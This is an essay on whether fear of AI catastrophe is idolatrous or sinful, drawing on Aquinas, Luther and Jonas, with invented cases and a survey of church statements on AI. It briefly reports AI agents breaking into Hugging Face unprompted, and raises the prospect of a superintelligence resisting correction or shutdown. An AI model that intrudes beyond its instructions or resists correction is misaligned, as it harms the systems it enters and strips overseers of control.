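In *Question 19. The gift of fear*, which New Advent publishes in English translation, Aquinas sorts fears by whether they turn a person towards God or away from him. Someone with servile fear avoids sin to escape punishment, while someone with filial fear dreads offending God as a child dreads offending a father. Worldly fear leads people to abandon God to escape pain or loss, as when the apostle Peter denied knowing Jesus.

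Aquinas leaves the natural fear of injury and death out of this classification, because people have it before they do anything good or bad with it. People fear losing what they love, and a fear is worldly when it comes from loving this world as one's final purpose. A mother who is afraid that AI will kill her children has a natural fear. The clearest sign that it had become worldly would be that she did something wrong to keep them safe.

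Fear can also be out of proportion. Aquinas, in the 1947 English edition of *The Summa Theologica*, calls fear sinful when it makes people avoid what they ought to endure for a greater good. He sees no sin in fearing evils that people cannot withstand and would gain nothing by enduring. Extinction seems a clear example, because nobody would gain anything by dying of an engineered pathogen, whereas a martyr's death may strengthen other believers.

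He also separates feelings from decisions. An excessive fear that stays in the feelings, such as worry about AI that keeps a churchgoer awake, is at most a minor sin. It becomes a grave sin when it makes a person willing to do what God forbids or to neglect what God commands.

Fear can be useful. Aquinas thought that fear leads people to seek advice and that moderate fear stimulates the mind, according to *The Effects of Fear*, Catholic Treasury Network's summary of another of his discussions. Catholic Treasury Network also reports that he thought people especially fear evils nobody can put right. This may help explain why a small chance of extinction can frighten people more than a large chance of losing their jobs.

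### Giving up and taking for granted

Aquinas uses "despair" to mean giving up hope of salvation. It rests on the false belief that God refuses to pardon people who repent. A person can despair without losing faith, by believing that God forgives sinners in general but will not forgive him. Presumption, as Aquinas describes it, rests on the opposite mistake of expecting God to pardon a person without repentance, or to give him heaven after he has stopped doing good.

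In *The Roots of Despair*, DeYoung explains that presumption and despair both treat an open future as settled. She compares them to two ways of neglecting a marriage. One wife makes no effort because her husband has promised to stay whatever she does, and another makes none because she is sure the marriage will fail. Similarly, a believer who is certain that God will stop a dangerous AI may skip a neighbourhood meeting on safety laws, and so may one who is certain that nobody can stop it.

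The Qur'an similarly warns against despairing of God's mercy (39:53) and against feeling safe from his plan (7:99).

Aquinas defines despair and presumption more narrowly than people do when they accuse others of them over AI. He says a doctor who despairs of curing a patient commits no sin, since the cure may be beyond the doctor's power. By the same reasoning, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99.5 percent is not guilty of despair in his sense. A Christian could accept that figure and still hope for heaven. DeYoung adds that this kind of despair is a vice, not an emotional state, so a teenager who feels hopeless about AI may need help from a friend or doctor more than a rebuke.

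The word "presumption" is limited in the same way, because people who expect God to prevent a disaster are not necessarily expecting him to pardon sins they haven't repented of. A critic can reasonably extend the word to people who count on rescue while neglecting their duties, since they too expect God's help without doing what he expects of them. But the critic cannot assume that Aquinas would have judged this fault as severely as presuming on forgiveness.

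### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

Aquinas allows people to fear a disaster. Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher, argued that they may have a duty to. Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which came out in German in 1979, based his ethics on metaphysics and not on religion, so an atheist could accept the argument. As Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, reconstructs it, it runs roughly as follows:

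1. Modern technology gives people the power to ruin life for generations not yet born.
2. People therefore have a duty to act in ways that allow genuine human life to continue.
3. They rarely act on a duty unless they feel its force, and they feel little for strangers who do not exist yet.
4. Fear moves people more reliably than hope does.
5. So they ought to imagine the harm to future generations vividly enough to fear it.

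Ferguson argues that the duty in step 5 is to use one's imagination, over which people have some control. This answers the objection that step 5 is unreasonable because nobody can feel afraid on command. For example, a driver who once nearly crashed at a junction can deliberately remember the near miss whenever she returns there, so that she takes more care.

Jonas was thinking mainly of slow environmental ruin, which he considered a greater threat than nuclear war. His third step matters less for AI because Hubinger's forecast concerns the next decade, so someone who accepts it can fear for children she already knows.

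Jonas also defended people whose warnings do not come true. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes him that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. This argument is fair if people heeded the warning and prevented the disaster, but someone who predicted a disaster that was never going to happen could use it too.

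The main objection is that people who stir up fear cannot control its effects. Ferguson notes that fear can paralyse people or turn into despair, resentment or stubborn denial, and that Jonas gives little guidance on how to make it productive. Jonas could answer that he called fear only a "useful first word" in ethics, but that doesn't explain what should follow it. He also doesn't say how much fear he expects of children, or of people with no power over the danger.

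The objection is also political. Jonas accepted that people might have to give up some freedom for a time in order to survive, and he thought a well-informed tyranny might cope better than liberal democracy. Thiel's claim that fear of catastrophe leads to tyranny therefore applies better to him than to most AI campaigners. But tyranny also endangers future generations, and people could use Jonas's method to make themselves fear that instead. Someone who fears both an uncontrolled AI and a world government cannot use the method to decide which fear to follow.

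### Three questions

Much of the argument about AI and idolatry runs three questions together:

1. How powerful may AI become?
2. How likely is a catastrophe?
3. How does a person stand towards that prospect?

Only the third is a question of idolatry. Someone who overestimates the machine or the danger is not mistaken about God unless he also believes the machine could escape God's control.

An attitude can be wrong without being idolatrous. Peter was a coward when he denied knowing Jesus, but it would be odd to say that he worshipped the servant girl who had recognised him.

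Whether a fear of AI is disordered depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Aquinas calls a fear disordered when it is out of proportion to the evil feared and to whatever a person gives up to avoid it. So a preacher who tells a congregation that their fear of AI is excessive is taking a position on how dangerous AI is, perhaps without noticing. He could avoid this by criticising only what people do out of fear, such as neglecting their families.

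### Two believers with the same forecast

In this invented example, Ruth and Martin belong to the same church, and both think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill half of humanity within twenty years.

Ruth organises a group that writes to legislators to ask for safety testing. Suppose the safeguards she supports would together cut the risk of half of humanity dying from 10 percent to 9. Half of humanity is about 4 billion people, so the safeguards would save about 40 million lives on average. Ruth's own share of the credit would be tiny, but the cause is plainly worth some of her time.

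Martin stops planning for the future. He now spends the $200 a month he had been saving for his daughter's education, and he gives up teaching the church's teenagers because he sees no point in preparing them for a future they won't have. He is behaving as though the catastrophe were certain, but by his own figure there is a 90 percent chance that they will have a future.

New evidence then persuades them both that the chance is only 1 percent. The same safeguards would now cut it to 0.9 percent and save 4 million lives on average, a tenth as many as before. Ruth still has good reason to support the safeguards, but a cause such as malaria prevention may now be a better use of some of her time. Spending fewer evenings on AI would not mean she had become complacent.

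Martin's daughter now has a 99 percent chance of needing the money, so his decision to stop saving is even more unwise than before. His duty to the teenagers hasn't changed, because it never depended on their living for another twenty years. Even if he had accepted Soares's figure of more than 95 percent, he would have had a good reason to stop saving but not to stop teaching, just as a dying man may sensibly cancel his pension contributions but should still be kind to his grandchildren.

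If Martin still trusts God to save him, he has not despaired in Aquinas's sense, though he has neglected people who rely on him. We cannot tell from the numbers whether he does. Aquinas thought that despair often grows out of sadness, and that a very sad person thinks only of sad things unless he makes a great effort. A friend might therefore help Martin more by getting him back into the classroom than by correcting his theology.

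### The pastor and the engineer

A pastor tells his congregation not to worry about AI. Whether he is at fault depends on why he says it. If he has read the arguments and thinks the danger is small, he has made a judgment about likelihood and may be honestly mistaken. Or he might mean only that they should not let fear rule them.

In New Advent's *Question 126. Fearlessness*, Aquinas traces the failure to fear real dangers to a lack of love, to pride or to dullness. A pastor who is calm about a plague because he is going to heaven may love life on earth, including his neighbours' lives, less than he should. A proud pastor may assume that nothing so terrible could happen to people like him. A third may not have understood the danger, but Aquinas excuses this only if he could not have helped it. That excuse is hard to claim for anyone who could have read about the danger.

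The pastor might quote Jesus's command not to fear those who kill the body (Matthew 10:28). Aquinas takes such commands to mean that people should not abandon justice to save their lives. But he thinks they should still fear death because it would cut short the good they could do for themselves and others.

The engineer's case is harder. She thinks a careless rival is about to build a dangerous AI, so she builds one herself, hoping to finish first and use hers to stop the other. The founders of several AI companies have given similar reasons. Aquinas excuses a man who gives a robber money out of fear for his life, since losing money is a lesser evil than dying. He does not fully excuse someone who sins to avoid being killed, but he blames him less because frightened people act less freely.

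Her case then depends on whether building the system is more like paying the robber or committing a sin. If she has to lie to regulators to build it, Aquinas's answer is that she may not, because he holds that every lie is a sin. If she only takes a risk to reduce a larger one, the answer depends on whether she does reduce it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rival's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and hers has a 6 percent chance. If hers replaces the rival's, she has made the world safer. But if both companies finish their systems and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 15 percent.

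Aquinas also recognised a kind of presumption in which people rely too much on their own power. He says that it comes from a desire for glory, and that such people are especially drawn to novelties because these win more admiration. The engineer could test herself by asking whether she would be glad if a treaty stopped both projects, or if somebody else solved the problem and got the credit. If she would be disappointed, fear of the rival is probably not her only motive, though passing the test would not make her system safe.

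### The campaigner and the man who waits

Single-mindedness is weak evidence of idolatry, though critics may say that a campaigner who thinks of nothing but AI safety has made AI her god. Thomas Clarkson spent seven years riding thousands of miles around Britain to collect evidence against the slave trade, until his health broke down. Few Christians now think he made an idol of slavery or of its abolition.

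Aquinas held that fear comes from love, so one way to judge her fear is to look at what she is trying to protect. If she works late because she loves her children, her fear has a good source, but she should still notice if she has stopped seeing them. Another test is how she would react to good news. If she mainly wanted people to be safe, she would be relieved to learn that the risk was 1 percent and not 10. If she was angry and refused to look at the evidence, the campaign itself might have become what she lived for.

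The last case is a believer who expects AI to cure death and has decided to wait for it. In his discussion of fear, Aquinas observes that hope has two objects, the good a person wants and the help he expects to get it through. This man wants never to die, and he relies on AI to make that possible.

He has probably misjudged what AI could give him. If AI ended ageing and disease but one person in 2,000 still died in an accident each year, people would still die, after about 2,000 years on average. Christians hope for something medicine does not offer, a life that no accident can end.

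The waiting matters more than this mistake. If he puts off making peace with his brother because he expects AI to give him centuries to do it, he is neglecting a duty. The idolatry charge fits this case better than any of the others, at least on Luther's definition. But if he takes whatever treatments AI provides, lives as though he might die next week and trusts God for the rest, the charge hardly applies. Jonas, who ends his book with a critique of utopian hopes, would probably have had doubts even about this more careful man.

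### Where the verdict stays disputed

Aquinas and Luther would disagree about several of these people. None of them is an idolater under Aquinas's narrow definition, because none of them worships a machine, and their failings are of other kinds. Luther asks where a person's heart rests, so he might find an idol in Martin's dread, the campaigner's cause or the waiting man's hope. The definition a church chooses affects what its pastors tell such people. A man who is told that he has neglected his daughter can start saving again, but if he is told that he has a false god in his heart, he may not know how to find out whether it is true.

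Believers also disagree about how far a duty to act extends, and Riedener's argument does not settle this. Aquinas holds that nobody may omit what God commands, but God has not explicitly commanded anyone to campaign for AI safety. Moore would probably want even people with no influence over AI to do something, but theologians would have to say how much.

Two Christians who accept the same forecast and the same rule against doing evil to prevent a greater evil could still disagree about the engineer. One might think that exposing strangers to a 6 percent chance of death without asking them is a permissible risk, while the other thinks it is wrong in itself.

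## How religious bodies have weighed warnings of extinction

Churches have had to comment on AI without first settling what counts as an idol or how much risk an engineer may impose on strangers. Their official statements contain less argument than individual writers' essays, but they are better evidence of what organised religion is prepared to ask for, because a denomination or a bishops' conference has to find words that many people will accept and often sends them to a government. If the complacency objection is right, bodies that warn against making an idol of AI will also play down the chance of a catastrophe.

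### The Vatican

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued under Pope Francis, discusses extinction and idolatry within a few paragraphs of each other. In paragraph 101, it says that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in technology that could threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself", and that this danger "demands serious attention".

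The Vatican's concern about extinction starts with weapons. It reasons that machines able to kill precisely without a human decision are only a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. Researchers such as Hubinger start from the difficulty of giving any very capable system the right goals, and they would still worry if every army gave up autonomous weapons. The Vatican therefore takes the danger seriously but gives only part of the case for it, and the ban it wants on weapons that choose their own targets would address only that part.

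In the next paragraph, the Vatican calls the risks theoretical and says that misuse by malicious people is "the more immediate and pressing concern". This doesn't play down catastrophe, since a small group that used AI to make a pathogen would be misusing it. The Vatican's reason for this ranking is weaker. It argues that AI is "like any tool" an extension of human power, and that history shows how people abuse power. The comparison to a tool was easier to accept in January 2025 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

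The Vatican also writes of preventing humanity from "spiraling into self-destruction" and quotes John Paul II's remark that people can now turn the world into a garden or a pile of rubble. It does not say that God would stop them. The commenter on the priest's essay argued from the creed that humanity must survive until Christ returns. Catholics recite the same creed, but the Vatican does not make that argument here.

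The Vatican discusses idolatry a little later, in connection with people who turn to AI for meaning or fulfilment. It says that putting something humans have made in God's place is idolatry, and that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which had mouths but could not speak. It adds that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, because humans design the machine, train it on their own work and keep it running. These warnings concern people who want something from AI, but the Vatican does not accuse those who fear it of idolatry. Doing so would be inconsistent with telling readers, four paragraphs earlier, to take the danger seriously.

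Pope Leo XIV asked for more restraint in *Magnifica humanitas*, the encyclical (a formal teaching letter) he released on 25 May 2026. In paragraph 14, he declines to "condone naïve enthusiasms, nor fuel unfounded fears". He rejects only unfounded fears, so his position resembles the symmetry claim only in part, and a reader still has to find out which fears are unfounded.

According to *‘Magnifica humanitas’* (2026), a guide from the Catholic news site The Pillar, the pope observes that even the people who create AI systems do not fully understand them. He wants people to be able to identify who is responsible for each decision about AI, even if that slows development. He also says that aligning AI with human values is not enough, and calls for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

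Alignment researchers might reply that he has moved on too quickly, since nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. His point seems to be about power, because even a perfectly obedient system would leave control with whoever gave it orders. Both concerns could be right, and both are reasons to go more slowly.

He writes about disarming AI as well as slowing it, and his last chapter deals with war. But The Pillar's summary of the chapter on AI does not mention extinction. The main concerns in it are the concentration of power in a few companies, the hidden workers who keep the systems going, and users who become emotionally attached to chatbots.

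The pope is more critical of hope. He criticises transhumanists, and also posthumanists, who look forward to a new stage of evolution in which people merge with machines. He objects in part because these hopes may lead people to accept that some lives are less worthy than others, and then to justify "necessary sacrifices" that fall on the weakest. He is mostly predicting this conduct. He argues that Christians also hope to become more than they are, but expect this from God's grace.

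The encyclical opens with a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and humanity live together. In a passage quoted by Mint, the pope warns against "building a future that excludes God and reduces the other to a means". His model for the better city is Nehemiah, who organised the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls. The pope's advice concerns who takes part in the work and what it is for. He is not telling engineers to stop building, since both images are construction projects.

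### The American bishops

The Catholic bishops of the United States have started to lobby on the encyclical's principles. In September 2026, about seven technology experts from four companies talked to roughly 30 bishops for two and a half hours, according to Blaze Media's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026). More than a dozen bishops then visited members of Congress. A quotation under the article's headline, apparently about the experts, reads: "They don't understand why the machines are doing certain things, and it's frightened them."

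If the bishops did hear that, it has had little visible effect on what they ask for. Their 2025 letter to congressional leaders, announced in USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*, had already offered ethical principles and policy recommendations. According to Blaze Media, it called for human oversight of hiring decisions and weapons, protection for children online, and public accountability when governments use AI. WFTV's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, reports similar requests. A new task force will press for "clear guardrails", monitor the effect on jobs and collect good practice on young people's use of AI.

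The bishops also updated their investment rules, which other Catholic institutions follow. They will not invest in companies whose AI fails "to safeguard the dignity of the human person". It is unclear whether a company racing to build superintelligence fails this test. The rule would be one of the stronger steps any church has taken if the bishops decided that such a company does fail, but it would have no bearing on extinction if they applied it only to harms such as online exploitation.

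Archbishop Paul Coakley, the president of the bishops' conference, called AI "a faint reflection of human intelligence" and said that "it's ours to guide and correct". People who warn of extinction doubt that a superintelligence would let anyone correct it. Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese is in Silicon Valley, chairs the task force and says the bishops don't know much about technology but are "learning quickly".

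### American evangelicals

Southern Baptist officials came close to the symmetry claim in 2019. The research institute of the denomination's policy arm published a twelve-article statement of principles, which many other evangelicals signed. The signers held that AI is "not worthy of man's hope, worship, or love" (Mind Matters, *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed*, 2019). They also wrote that Christians "must not fear the future" or any new technology (The Christian Post, *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*). They reasoned that God is sovereign over history and that nothing will ever supplant the image of God in human beings.

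This general appeal to providence does not rule out a catastrophe. The signers did not call fear idolatrous, and they rejected any use of AI that degrades people. They also denied that technology can be a moral agent, but a machine can do harm without being one.

In June 2023, two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning about extinction, the Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution on AI. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* calls it probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denomination. The delegates asked for "the utmost care and discernment" and welcomed "unprecedented opportunities for advancement".

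In May 2025, some evangelical leaders sent President Trump a letter that was mostly optimistic about AI but warned of "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that no one knows how to control", according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals dub Trump AI president, call for advisory council*. The ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez led the effort. Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill providing protections to victims* reports 18 signers, while other outlets say about a dozen. The signers mainly asked for an advisory council that would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do, a small request compared with the danger they described.

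The evangelical signers told Trump that he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence to also guide AI", according to 860 AM The Answer's *Evangelical leaders call on Trump to lead with godly wisdom*. They invoked providence to urge a politician to act, much as Mordecai did with Esther, though in more flattering terms, whereas critics of providence usually complain that it gives people a reason to relax. The appeal doesn't seem to have persuaded Trump about extinction, since sixteen months later he said he had no concerns about AI causing it.

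In TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, the reporter asks what space a God-like machine would leave for God. The letter's signers did not treat this as a simple matter, and wrote that an intelligence beyond human abilities raises "profound theological and ethical questions". A theologian who follows Aquinas can answer more easily that a machine dependent on a power station would no more displace God than a Roman emperor did.

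### The Rome statement

On 23 October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Rome. The signers included Johnnie Moore, the Israeli writer Micah Goodman, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. They refused to "idolize or worship AI" and opposed superintelligence until there is agreement that it is safe, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The statement is good evidence against a general version of the complacency objection, because its signers both rejected the worship of AI and asked for the most dangerous kind to be delayed.

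It is less clear how much the signers care about the request to wait, which is not among the statement's five main principles. Those are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good, and on their own they might suggest that the signers mainly wanted better chatbots. Kim called the principles the "moral architecture of the AI age" in a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026). Participants reaffirmed them at a second summit in May 2026, according to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*.

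In a separate statement the same week, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, was among the signers, though he signed in a personal capacity and not on behalf of the Vatican.

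In 2025 the National Association of Evangelicals also joined other religious groups in asking Congress not to stop states from regulating AI, according to its *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*. The association argued that both federal and state governments have a part in protecting people from harm. State regulation matters for extinction risk because some of the first American laws on catastrophic risk, such as New York's RAISE Act, are state laws.

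The association published its policy statement on AI in October 2026, two months after the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on the subject. Mint mentions both but does not describe what either group concluded about idols or extinction, so neither is evidence for or against the complacency objection.

Baptists were mainly concerned with ministry. In June 2026, Southern Baptist leaders issued Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). Its main points are that ministers should seek wisdom, oppose deception and protect their people's privacy, and that technology is not morally neutral. In November, Alabama Baptists adopted a resolution on AI at their annual meeting (The Alabama Baptist, *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions*, 2026). Their state mission board was reminding believers that AI is a tool that does not supersede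 faith in God or the Bible (Yaffee, *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, 2026), which addresses worries about worship but not about safety.

### Other religious bodies

Jewish and Muslim leaders appear mostly as partners in joint statements. The National Association of Evangelicals calls the October 2025 text the "Rome Call for AI Ethics", which is also the name of an older document. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft and IBM signed the older document in 2020, and Jewish and Muslim representatives added their names in January 2023. Its principles, such as transparency, reliability and privacy, cover the proper design and use of AI systems in general. They do not address whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

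Some Jewish work has focused on responsibility. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism in America approved a ruling by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on who is liable for harm that an autonomous machine causes, and whether a machine can fulfil a religious commandment for its owner. Like the pope, Rabbi Harris Bor of the London School of Jewish Studies has raised the question of who controls AI. He said at the Athens summit that AI's power "is concentrated in the hands of a few but could empower the many", as quoted in Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith* (2026).

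Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, gave the most hopeful speech in Athens. He wants AI to have a moral compass that helps people everywhere "do good and become their best self". A strict critic might call it idolatry to expect so much of a machine, though Gong also said that people, not technology, must take responsibility for the future. He wants AI to become "as morally good as we make it powerful", and he proposed that people of many traditions continually test AI models.

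Gong's main evidence was a set of studies that found systematic religious bias in current AI systems. Testing for bias is worthwhile, but it would not show whether a system will resist being switched off. Church News, which belongs to Gong's church, reports broad agreement between him and the pope. They seem to differ in emphasis, since Gong talks mostly about making AI good and the pope adds that politicians must be able to slow it down.

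The National Council of the Churches of Christ in the USA, which represents 37 denominations and about 30 million people, met in Philadelphia a month after Coxon's resignation. Its board approved statements on religious freedom, a proposal to livestream an execution, hardship in Cuba, and voting, but none on AI. According to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026), AI was the subject of a breakfast roundtable, and the council plans a longer meeting in early 2027 to work on "guidance and guardrails". The lack of a statement seems to reflect a busy organisation rather than a judgement that AI is harmless, since executions and elections have set dates and nobody can say when a catastrophe would happen.

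Religious leaders have found it easier to agree on weapons. In April 2026 a group of them urged Congress to limit AI weapons (Axios, *Faith leaders urge Congress to limit AI weapons*, 2026). Churches have long argued about war, so they can apply existing teaching to AI weapons without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. In Britain, when Croft, a former bishop, refused to dismiss warnings of extinction, he was giving his own opinion, not Church of England policy.

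### Idols and danger compared

| Statement | Names idolatry | Names extinction or loss of control | Asks for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical statement of principles, 2019 | In effect: AI is not worthy of hope, worship or love | No warning in its call not to fear the future | Rejects uses that degrade people |
| *Antiqua et nova*, January 2025 | Yes | Yes, by way of autonomous weapons | Yes, including a ban on such weapons |
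| Evangelical leaders' letter to Trump, May 2025 | Raises "spiritual implications" | Yes, loss of control | Asks for an advisory council |
| Rome Joint Statement, October 2025 | Yes | Yes, in its condition that superintelligence be safe | Yes, no superintelligence until there is agreement that it is safe |
| *Magnifica humanitas*, May 2026 | Warns of a new Tower of Babel | Not in The Pillar's summary of its AI chapter | Yes, politics able to slow AI down |
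| National Council of Churches' statements, October 2026 | Not about AI | Not about AI | Not yet |
| US Catholic bishops, November 2026 | Not in the Associated Press report | Not in the Associated Press report | Yes, guardrails and an investment rule |

Religious bodies that warn of idolatry do not generally play down the danger of extinction. The Vatican and the Rome signers warned of both. The 2019 statement fits the complacency objection best, because its signers told Christians not to fear any technology, on the grounds that God is sovereign. But they wrote when an AI that could hold a long conversation was still a novelty and few people outside a small field were discussing extinction. The evidence would be stronger if a church had repeated the advice in the autumn of 2026 and added that no safeguards were needed.

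Official bodies that neglect extinction mostly write about other subjects instead. Bishops and pastors know people who have lost jobs and parents whose children talk to chatbots all night, but they have no experience of superintelligence. They also usually start from human dignity, which lets them ask for limits without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. This helps a committee whose members would never agree on an estimate, but it is less useful to a legislator, who needs some idea of how large the danger is to decide how much delay to impose.

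These documents show what religious leaders will sign, which may be very different from what congregations hear. A priest could read his parish paragraph 105 of *Antiqua et nova*, on idols, and leave out paragraph 101, on the survival of humanity. He would be quoting the Vatican accurately, but his parishioners might think the only danger is worshipping AI.
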